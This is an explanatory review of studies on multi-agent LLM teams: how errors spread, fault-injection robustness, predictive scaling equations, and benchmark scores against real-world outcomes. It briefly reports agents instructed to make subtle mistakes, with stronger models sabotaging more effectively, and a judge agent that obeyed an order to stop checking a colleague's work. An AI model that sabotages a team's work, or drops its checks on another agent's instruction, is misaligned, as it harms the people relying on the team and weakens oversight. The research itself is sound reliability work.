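1 − (1 − βs₁) × (1 − βs₂) × … × (1 − βsₖ)

Here k is the number of colleagues whose messages the agent reads, s is the chance that a given colleague already holds the error, and β is the chance that one message passes it on. The best-fitting β was 0.37 for teams in which everyone talks to everyone and 0.92 for chains. At 0.37, an agent has a 37% chance of picking up the error from one misled colleague and a 75% chance from three. By the end, 98% of agents in the fully connected teams and 92% in the chains held the error, so the topology affected the speed of the spread more than its extent. In both cases, the fitted chance that an agent dropped the error was at most 2.5% per round. Xie and colleagues fitted these curves to runs they had already observed, so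 the close match is not a successful forecast.

Where the error entered made a much larger difference. In the frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent (the hub) passes messages between workers. An error that entered at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks, while one that entered through a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These figures count agents that relied on the error. A hub can therefore limit how far workers' errors spread, though it still spreads its own. The experiment did not measure how often the team's final result was wrong.

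Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, measured how well teams pass on both true and false information. They wrote 900 tasks from software and data engineering. In some tasks, they gave one agent a marked item, such as the name of a data source, and recorded how far it travelled through the team. In others, they gave one agent a false statement and recorded the share of later responses that relied on it. The table compares chains, teams in which separate branches merge at one agent, and fully connected teams.

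| | Marked item, chain | Marked item, merging | Marked item, fully connected | False statement, chain | False statement, merging | False statement, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 49.4% | 100% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 64.4% | 100% | 24.1% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 100% | 16.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
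| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 100% | 55.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |

Fully connected teams were best at keeping the marked item, but with three of the four models they also spread the false statement most. Teams with merging branches were worst at keeping the marked item and best at stopping the false statement, likely because an agent that reconciles several inputs often drops information found in only one of them, whether it is true or false. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a related result from another benchmark, Silo-Bench, in which agents exchanged the right information but failed to combine it into a right answer.

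The evidence is much stronger for the marked items than for the false statements, where topology had a statistically clear effect only for Llama. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for one topology, so comparing topologies also meant comparing different tasks, although they checked that subject and complexity did not explain the result for marked items. They did not test whether either measure predicts a team's success at its task.

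### Whether stronger models make more robust teams

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better model detects more of the other agents' mistakes, using GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3. It introduced 15 types of fault into three systems and calculated a robustness score, which is the number of tasks a system solves with the fault divided by the number it solves without it. A system that solves 80 tasks without the fault and 20 with it scores 25%.

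| System and fault | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, false statements in agents' output | 23.3% | 45.3% |
| MetaGPT, a plan that can't work | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| Table-Critic, an agent with confused roles | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| Table-Critic, a judge told to trust its colleague | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Table-Critic answers questions about tables by having one agent propose an answer, a judge check it, and another agent correct any mistakes. For the last row, the researchers told the judge to accept the first agent's work without checking, and then put errors into that work. GPT-5 usually obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. Without a fault, the GPT-5 team answered 87.0% of the questions correctly and the DeepSeek team 78.3%. The scores imply that the fault reduced accuracy to about 5% for the GPT-5 team and 55% for the DeepSeek team. A developer who chose the model with the higher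 fault-free score would have picked the one that did much worse under this fault.

GPT-5 did better when the fault was a false statement or a bad plan and its instructions were sound. The large reversal came from an instruction to stop checking, which the stronger model followed more faithfully, so it doesn't show that stronger models are generally worse at catching mistakes. Meiklejohn concludes that agents should be able to question what they receive. Huang and colleagues' results support this, since they got gains from telling agents to challenge each other.

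Huang and colleagues found a similar effect. When they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, teams using GPT-4o lost 18.2 points and teams using GPT-3.5 lost 11.4, because the stronger model was better at sabotage. When they put errors directly into messages instead, the losses were nearly equal, at 11.3 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-3.5. Agents that fail by accident haven't been told to hide their mistakes, so the second comparison is probably the better guide to accidental errors.

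Among the smaller models that Mazumder and colleagues tested, stronger models tended to be more robust, but the relationship was loose. Llama 3.1 8B ranked lowest of the four on a public leaderboard and did worst on all their measures. Qwen ranked highest and was best at preserving marked items. GPT 4.1 mini spread false statements slightly less than Qwen, but that difference could be due to chance.

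Zhou and colleagues tested one set of faults with every model and topology. Switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat team rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%, because even a stronger model can't use evidence it never receives. The comparison may favor the flat team, though, since the range of models was narrow and two of the five kinds of fault occurred exactly where the flat team had a backup route.

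### Why the rankings differ

The topology labels are unreliable. Huang and colleagues class the two-agent system Camel as flat, Xie and colleagues put it among teams in which every agent talks to every other, and Jia and colleagues describe its structure as linear. Comparing the faults and the routes around them, rather than the labels, removes most of the disagreement.

| | Fault | Where it entered | What could limit the damage | Best design |
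|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An agent's work contains subtle mistakes | Mostly a worker | Other agents work on the same question and another agent decides | Hierarchical |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages are lost, late, incomplete or altered | Mostly the handoff of evidence | An undamaged copy reaches the deciding agent | Flat |
| Xie and colleagues | An agent receives a false notice | The hub or the edge | The hub doesn't pass on a worker's error | Hub design, for errors at the edge |
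| Mazumder and colleagues, marked items | Information gets lost on the way | Passing from agent to agent | Every agent gets the original message | Fully connected |
| Mazumder and colleagues, false statements | An agent starts with a false belief | One agent | An agent that merges branches drops the statement | Merging branches |

In each case, the best design either gave the deciding agent access to sound information or stopped bad information before it spread. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical teams had neither protection against a damaged handoff, so their poor result doesn't contradict MAD's good one. The direct route that helped so much against lost messages would not help against a faulty worker, because both routes would carry the same wrong evidence.

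Even broad names for faults can mislead, because studies use the same name for different faults. Jia and colleagues tested duplicated, looping and misdirected messages, which MetaGPT's fixed rules filter out. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes under these faults, and Jia and colleagues conclude that communication faults do the least damage. Zhou and colleagues used communication faults that removed or changed information the team needed, and nearly all their chains failed.

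The tests give more consistent results about kinds of failure. Huang and colleagues found that semantic errors in code did more damage on average than syntax errors. Self-collaboration lost 35.3 points to semantic errors but only 0.6 to syntax errors, because the system includes a compiler that catches broken code. Jia and colleagues found that MetaGPT and Table-Critic recovered from most badly formatted tool requests, but that automatic format checks missed well-formed messages with false content. The incomplete messages that went unnoticed in Zhou and colleagues' runs fit the same pattern. It's therefore reasonable to expect well-formed but wrong messages to be a main source of undetected failures in deployment too, although these experiments can't show how common they will be.

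### What a tester must know about real faults

To turn test results into a forecast, a developer has to combine them with the rates of real faults. If only one fault occurs at a time, the share of tasks that fail because of faults is

r₁ × d₁ + r₂ × d₂ + … + rₙ × dₙ

Here r is how often a given fault occurs per task, and d is the chance that the fault makes the team fail. Fault injection measures d, but r depends on the deployment.

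Zhou and colleagues show how much the rates matter. The table covers shop administration tasks that teams on DeepSeek had completed without a fault, and gives the share that failed when one message went missing.

| Lost message | Chain fails | Flat team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Information returned to the worker | 27.8% | 24.1% |
| Evidence for the decision | 100% | 5.6% |

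If each message goes missing in 1% of tasks, lost messages cause the chain to fail on 1.37% of tasks and the flat team on 0.43%. If the software detects lost evidence and always resends it successfully, the last row no longer matters and both designs fail on 0.37% of tasks, so the flat team's advantage disappears without any change to the agents. This is realistic, because resending raised success from 0% to 100% when Zhou and colleagues tested it against lost messages.

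The figures for d also depend on the task. In shop administration, a worker that loses a piece of information can often look it up again. Of 110 DeepSeek runs with this fault in chains and hierarchical teams, 82 later got another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. On discussion-forum, software-repair and office tasks, the researchers found no such opportunity to recover the information, and every comparable run failed when the request or the returned information went missing.

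The rates of real faults are hard to estimate. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sorted 385 real faults in agent software into 34 types, but the number of examples of a type doesn't show how often it occurs per task. Network statistics don't directly give this rate either. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network in 3,600 runs and found none of the effects on messages that they were tracking in 36% of them. Corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept an altered message, so a high rate of packet corruption wouldn't justify a test with a high rate of altered messages.

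The tester also has to know whether one cause can affect several routes at once. In a small follow-up experiment, the flat team succeeded in all 18 runs when altered evidence affected only its main route, and in none of 18 when the same fault affected every route. Ariane 5's backup unit similarly failed from the same cause as its primary unit. A test that damages one route at a time can't estimate how often several will fail together.

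A developer could try to estimate these rates from records of past failures, but the records will be incomplete if they include only failures that raised an alarm. Suppose that lost evidence and incomplete evidence each cause 100 failures. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, the records would include all 100 failures from lost evidence but only about 24 from incomplete evidence. The developer would conclude that lost evidence caused about four times as many failures, and might add a second route even though the team needed a better check on what its messages contain.

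## Predicting the best agent team from one benchmark to the next

Fault injection compares teams after something has gone wrong. Before that, a developer has to decide whether a task needs a team and how to organise one. Trying every option on real work is expensive, so a formula that predicted the best one from a few measurable properties would be useful. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the most systematic attempt at such a formula. The researchers posted the first version in December 2025 and had substantially revised it by April 2026.

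### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In the independent team, three agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The flat team has three agents that debate for three rounds, and the hierarchical team has a coordinator and three workers. The hybrid team is like the hierarchical one but adds some messages between the workers. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, the study's term for combinations of model, benchmark and architecture (the single agent or one of the four teams).

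Kim and colleagues kept prompts and tools the same throughout. They also tried to match computing budgets, but the match seems loose. On the first four benchmarks, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hierarchical team took 27.7. Their success rates were almost equal, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The team must have used about three times as many tokens, so extra computation may explain part of any advantage it had.

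*An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (2026) reports that an experiment by Tran and Kiela found that single agents can match or beat several team designs when both get the same number of reasoning tokens.

### Financial analysis and step-by-step planning

The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

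| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | Hierarchical | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | Flat | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | Flat | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | Independent | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | Hybrid | −2% | −15% |
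| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | Hybrid | −39% | −70% |

The often-quoted 80.8% gain is a relative increase, from 34.9% to 63.1% of questions answered correctly. A typical finance question requires information from several kinds of source, such as news and company filings. A single agent searched them one after another and ran out of turns before it had covered enough of them. A coordinator could send workers to different sources at once and combine what they found.

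In PlanCraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The hierarchical team split this work, assigning the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work, and the messages between the agents used up budget.

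The 70% loss, from 56.8% to 17.0%, occurred with the independent team, whose agents sent each other no messages, so communication can't explain it. A likelier cause is that each agent was allowed fewer steps and nobody chose among the three results. A team that kept the best attempt might have done much better, so the loss reflects this way of combining work as much as it reflects planning.

Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of architectures stayed stable across benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.89. That is hard to reconcile with their own averages, in which the single agent came last on Finance Agent and first on PlanCraft, and the rank correlation between those two benchmarks is −0.4. They also rate each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and suggest that teams help below about 0.40. But the benchmarks where teams helped most and hurt most have nearly the same complexity,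 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft. Software repair is rated only 0.255, yet every kind of team did worse than the single agent there on average.

Mixing models in a team didn't reliably help either. On BrowseComp-Plus, hierarchical teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed flat teams scored 2 points higher, a small difference on 100 tasks.

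All these scores count finished tasks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* (Meiklejohn, 2026) points out that most benchmarks used for teams were made for single agents and don't record how a team recovers when one member fails. The team that scores best here may therefore not be the one that copes best with faults.

### What the equation predicts

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation with 20 parameters that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination, such as messages per turn. To test the equation, they split the configurations into five groups, fitted it to four of them and predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had left out each group once.

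The full equation had a cross-validated R², the share of variation in success rates that its predictions account for, of 0.373. A four-parameter model using only capability, tools and agent count reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing to the forecast. The full equation also had the worst AIC of the four versions compared, at −236.3, while the simple model scored −238.8. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better, but Kim and colleagues say the full equation has the best score.

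Even the simple model may generalize less well to other tasks than it seems to. Each of the six benchmarks has a different number of tools (2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 16), so an apparent effect of the number of tools could come from any other difference between the benchmarks.

The equation seems to work much better for choosing an architecture than for predicting success rates. According to Kim and colleagues, it picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model that uses capability alone. But these configurations come from benchmarks that were also used to fit the equation. When it is used to choose an architecture for GPT-5 on PlanCraft, for example, it may already have been fitted to other models' results on PlanCraft. A harder comparison would be a rule that picks the architecture that worked best for the other models on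 the same benchmark.

There are also only 52 pairs of model and benchmark, and the best architecture for each is often uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration ran only 20 tasks. In 10 of the 16 pairs from these two benchmarks, the top architecture tied with the runner-up or beat it by one task.

Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in Google's announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that the model identifies the best architecture for "87% of unseen tasks". A reader could easily take this to mean new kinds of work. The revised paper more cautiously presents the model as a tool for "known task regimes". Kim and colleagues also repeated the test with a whole benchmark left out each time, which is much closer to a developer's situation. They give no figure for the result and say only that it shows how hard it is to predict absolute success rates on a different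 kind of task.

They do give figures for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. All three have the same capability score, so the equation made the same predictions for each.

| | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Flat | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
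| Hierarchical | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The predictions were reasonably close, off by 7.7 points on average, but the equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three models and was wrong each time. A developer who followed it would have scored 6 to 9 points below the best team, and with GPT-5.2 would have done better using a single agent. Kim and colleagues argue that their equation predicts rankings more reliably than success rates. On these three models it predicted success rates more reliably, although three models on one familiar benchmark are a small test.

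### Effects that faded with two more benchmarks

The first version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, without SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and reported a cross-validated R² of 0.513. R² fell to 0.373 with all six benchmarks. Several effects also lost statistical significance, conventionally a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The table compares the revised paper's fit to the original four benchmarks with its fit to all six. Overhead is the extra computation a team uses, and efficiency is the success rate adjusted for the number of turns.

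| Factor | p-value, four benchmarks | p-value, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 0.005 | 0.611 |
| Overhead × number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.211 |
| Messages per turn | 0.039 | 0.585 |
| Efficiency | 0.021 | 0.733 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

The first version also reported that returns accelerate as models become more capable and that errors do more damage on tasks with many tools. Neither effect was significant when Kim and colleagues repeated the fit on the four original benchmarks, so changes in their analysis, not the new data, explain why the effects disappeared.

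The effects in the last two rows remained significant, but these p-values treat the 260 configurations as independent, even though configurations on the same benchmark have much in common. After Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-values rose to 0.205 for efficiency and tools, and 0.105 for single-agent score and number of agents. With only six benchmarks, this correction is so strict that a real effect could fail it. Still, the drop in R² is what one would expect if the equation had been partly fitted to the peculiarities of four benchmarks.

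### The 45% rule

The study's most practical result is a rule of thumb that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms in the equation. One adds 0.040 for the number of agents, and the other subtracts 0.236 for the number of agents multiplied by the single-agent score. With all inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, the two cancel when the single-agent score is

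0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17

standard deviations above average, or about 45%. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The 0.236 belongs to the interaction whose p-value rose to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single-agent score on its own remains significant. That term shows only that success rates are higher where a single agent does well, not that adding agents stops helping.

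On the two added benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But a developer has to choose a team before knowing which will be best. Always choosing the hierarchical team would have lost in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the nine cases below 45%, it would have won five, tied two and lost two. The rule was therefore more reliable for ruling out a team than for predicting a gain.

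The check is also biased towards showing that teams help weak agents more. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its score is too low and the team's gain looks too large. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated a check of the same size and found that the rule would be right about 60% of the time even if gains didn't depend on the single agent's ability.

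Yang and Shi then tested the rule on new tasks, using simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. Their hierarchical team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a second agent that read and changed the database, and a third that advised on company policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation had used with the same model and type of business.

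The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted all ten losses where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but so would a rule of never using a team. In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the first of these teams still lost by 10 points, while the second tied but used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

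This is good evidence that a low single-agent score isn't enough to make a team worthwhile. It is weaker evidence against teams in general, because Yang and Shi tested only one design, and it was seriously handicapped because the coordinator couldn't see the definitions of the tools it was asking the database agent to use. The database agent carried out only 25% of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as given, below the 90% standard Yang and Shi had set. Showing the coordinator the definitions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but they didn't repeat the full experiment.

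The kinds of failure changed more clearly. Out of 1,950 conversations for each system, the team ran out of budget in 666, while the single agent never did. The team failed to make a required change in another 268, compared with 126 for the single agent. The policy adviser was there partly to prevent wrongful database changes, but the main result was that the system more often did nothing. The team made wrongful changes in 43 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that could be due to chance.

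The result also changed with the choice of simulated customer. When Yang and Shi had an older model play the airline's customers, the one tie became a 10-point gain for the team. The difference could be due to chance, but a developer who ran only the second test would have chosen the team.

Two smaller studies complicate the rule further. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks and found that adding agents helped only if the underlying model was capable enough, and that intermediate sizes did best. This is consistent with a 45% ceiling, but suggests that there is also a minimum level of capability. Systems consistently repeated their success from run to run on fewer than half of the tasks they solved, another reason to distrust rankings based on 20 tasks. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026),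 a pilot study on sales-tax decisions, dividing the work gave 83.0% accuracy, against 76.5% for a single agent with a matched budget. The study's 40 cases were too few to rule out that the budget, rather than the number of agents, made the difference.

### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues' most quoted numbers are for error amplification: 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for flat teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for hierarchical teams. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4%. The 17.2 therefore does not mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, which would be impossible when the single agent already fails on more than half the tasks.

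The larger figures come from the token counts in records of the agents' work. Kim and colleagues describe these figures as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. Oddly, the highest figure belongs to independent teams, whose agents don't coordinate. Under the study's own classification of errors, these teams have a coordination failure rate of 0%. A mistake also can't pass from one independent agent to another, as it did in the teams that Xie and colleagues studied, but can only enter the combined answer unchecked.

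The study gives one value of this measure for each architecture, so the measure can't show which tasks or models are most at risk. The measure also didn't significantly predict success once the equation included the other factors (p = 0.66). Its interaction with the single-agent score had a p-value of 0.02, but was not significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

The evidence better supports the more modest claim that checking helps. Teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. A developer could reasonably conclude that a team should compare its agents' answers, but not that a coordinator makes a system four times as reliable.

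### The same five roles with two message formats

Kim and colleagues held prompts constant to isolate the effect of architecture, so they tested each team with only one set of prompts, though it could be built in many ways. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) shows how much this limitation can matter. Prajapati and Mohite built a chain of five roles that restate a problem, plan a solution, carry it out, check it and give a final answer. They ran all five on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was already old by 2026, and tested the chain on school arithmetic problems and short programming tasks.

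| | Arithmetic | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One direct call to the model | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| Five roles, JSON messages | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Five roles, plain-text messages | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Two calls, the second reviewing the first | 86.2% | 66.5% |

JSON is a data format with strict rules for brackets and quotation marks. According to Prajapati and Mohite, the model broke those rules in 30% to 40% of its messages. The software then passed the broken text to the next role, which had to work from a mixture of fragments. Plain text avoided the problem and raised the arithmetic score by 37 points, more than the 28-point gap between the best team and a single agent on Finance Agent.

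Prajapati and Mohite attribute the whole gain to the format, but they also rewrote each role's instructions when they changed it, so the 37 points are the combined effect of both changes. They also ran the JSON version on only 200 of the 500 arithmetic problems and 50 of the 164 programming tasks, so chance could account for several points of the difference, but not most of it. Larger models make far fewer formatting mistakes, so the effect will probably be smaller for them.

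The wording of a prompt could also reverse the ranking. In the two-call system, the first call alone scored 85.4% on arithmetic, and the review added less than a point. The direct call was also a single call to the same model, but its score differed from the first call's by ten points because the prompts differed. The plain-text chain scored between the two, so whether it beat a single call depended on that call's prompt.

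On programming tasks, the review corrected 4 programs and broke 51, mainly because its prompt required the model to write out the function again every time. Removing that instruction raised the score from 66.5% to 96.3%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have wrongly concluded that the review itself does harm.

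## Agent test scores against results in use

Kim and colleagues tried to predict results on one benchmark from results on others. The studies in this section compare an agent's benchmark score with a more demanding outcome for the same agent, such as whether maintainers accept its code or whether it can help real customers. They test single agents, but the results matter for teams too, because teams consist of such agents and often use the same automatic tests to decide which work to keep.

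### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on one try. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and online shop customers played by another language model. They also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, cites their finding that agents with a 60% success rate on one try may succeed on all of several tries only 25% of the time.

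If every try had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed three times out of three 22% of the time, and eight times out of eight 1.7% of the time. But tries at the same task aren't independent in this sense, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. A success suggests that the task is an easy one, so another success becomes more likely. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then

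pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

For two tries, this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with successes in place of failures. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same single-try score.

| Chance of success | One try | All of three tries | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 22% | 65% | 94% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the rest | 60% | 38% | 59% | 83% |
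| 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last two columns matter to a developer who builds an ensemble by running one agent several times. Voting helps the first agent a little and slightly hurts the second, and no number of retries helps the third. The single-try score doesn't show these differences, but it is enough to forecast total failures. A shop that serves 1,000 customers once each can expect about 400 failures from any of the three agents if its requests resemble the test.

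Real tasks do differ in difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran tau-bench's 115 shop tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. On at least three tasks, the agent failed all five times. Its average success rate was about 68%, so if all the tasks had been equally hard, it would be expected to fail all five times on fewer than one task.

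### Reworded requests and failing tools

Repeating a test exactly leaves out much of what varies in use, so Gupta also reworded the requests and made tools fail across 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or processing an order. The rewording included synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through a request. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, success fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the most heavily reworded ones. The failure rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%, so the score on the original wording poorly predicted performance on reworded requests, even within the same simulated offices and shops.

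The study provides less evidence about rankings. GPT-4o was three runs out of 160 behind Gemini on the original requests and one run ahead on the most heavily reworded ones, which is effectively a tie. Gupta also concludes that ReAct, a simple agent design, copes better with failing tools than Reflexion, which adds a reflection step after a failure. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance. Gupta's claim that single-try scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40% also looks too strong. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding twice was at most 12.5 percentage points for any type of task, although it would likely grow with more tries.

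Current models are inconsistent too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants in a family.

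Here, the stricter measure distinguishes models that score almost the same on the usual one. Twelve representative models all scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success within a family was enough, but between 19% and 92% when they had to be right throughout the family. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A developer could use this breakdown to decide which inputs need a second check.

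The 86% still does not predict how often these models fail on easy questions in use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The test therefore contains more traps than ordinary work does. They also limited the test to single questions, without tools or long tasks.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

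A benchmark score can also be misleading because it counts work that a user would reject. SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks Kim and colleagues used, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code passes automatic tests from the people who wrote the original fix.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early comparison of this kind of scoring with human review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two other open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that a project could have merged (added to its code) without changes. They estimated that the four solutions that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while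 a human took an average of 1.3 hours to do the whole task.

In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents to 95 problems without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI code by 0.68. The adjusted rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score.

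Based on the published counts, 56% of the agents' solutions passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged about 21% of all the solutions before the adjustment. Maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI code that passed, about half the rate for human code. The test score therefore poorly predicted the share of problems an agent could solve to a maintainer's satisfaction.

The ranking by test score matched the quality of the solutions better when the differences in score were large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five models, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 51 and produced substantially more acceptable solutions. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the number of acceptable solutions hardly changed, because most of the additional passing solutions had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61, although its code quality was substantially worse than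 that of the Anthropic models.

Automatic tests aren't designed to detect some of these faults, such as code that is hard to read or doesn't follow a project's conventions. But the maintainers also rejected some solutions for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which tests are supposed to catch.

METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but *SWE-Gate* (2026) reports a similar gap with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 produced 227 solutions that passed the usual tests, but only 160 of them also passed a second set of tests, which checked constraints on the change. Across four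 models, 34% of the solutions that passed the first set failed the second.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that some accept only the original author's change and reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers looked for this error in a sample of rejected solutions and found it on only one of 27 problems, so it doesn't offset the false passes. Stronger tests can change agents' rankings as well as their scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that one group added stronger tests to two versions of SWE-bench and changed the leaderboard rankings in about 25% to 41% of cases.

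These errors also affect any ensemble that keeps the first solution to pass its tests. If the maintainers' verdicts are typical, maintainers would reject more than half of what the ensemble submits.

### Simulated and real customers

Tau-bench tests agents with simulated customers, which makes thousands of conversations affordable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who played the same roles in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent, running GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. With most general-purpose models playing the customer, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. At that highest success rate, the simulation understated the failure rate by more than a third (22%, against 36% with people).

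The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They complained less when the agent made a mistake, and they tended to give all the details at once, while people left things out. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make one simulated customer more realistic by describing these differences in its instructions. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

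Seshadri and colleagues did a similar experiment with an older agent, GPT-4o, and participants from four countries. They chose 18 shop tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated rate was only about five points off overall, but it was much less accurate for individual groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

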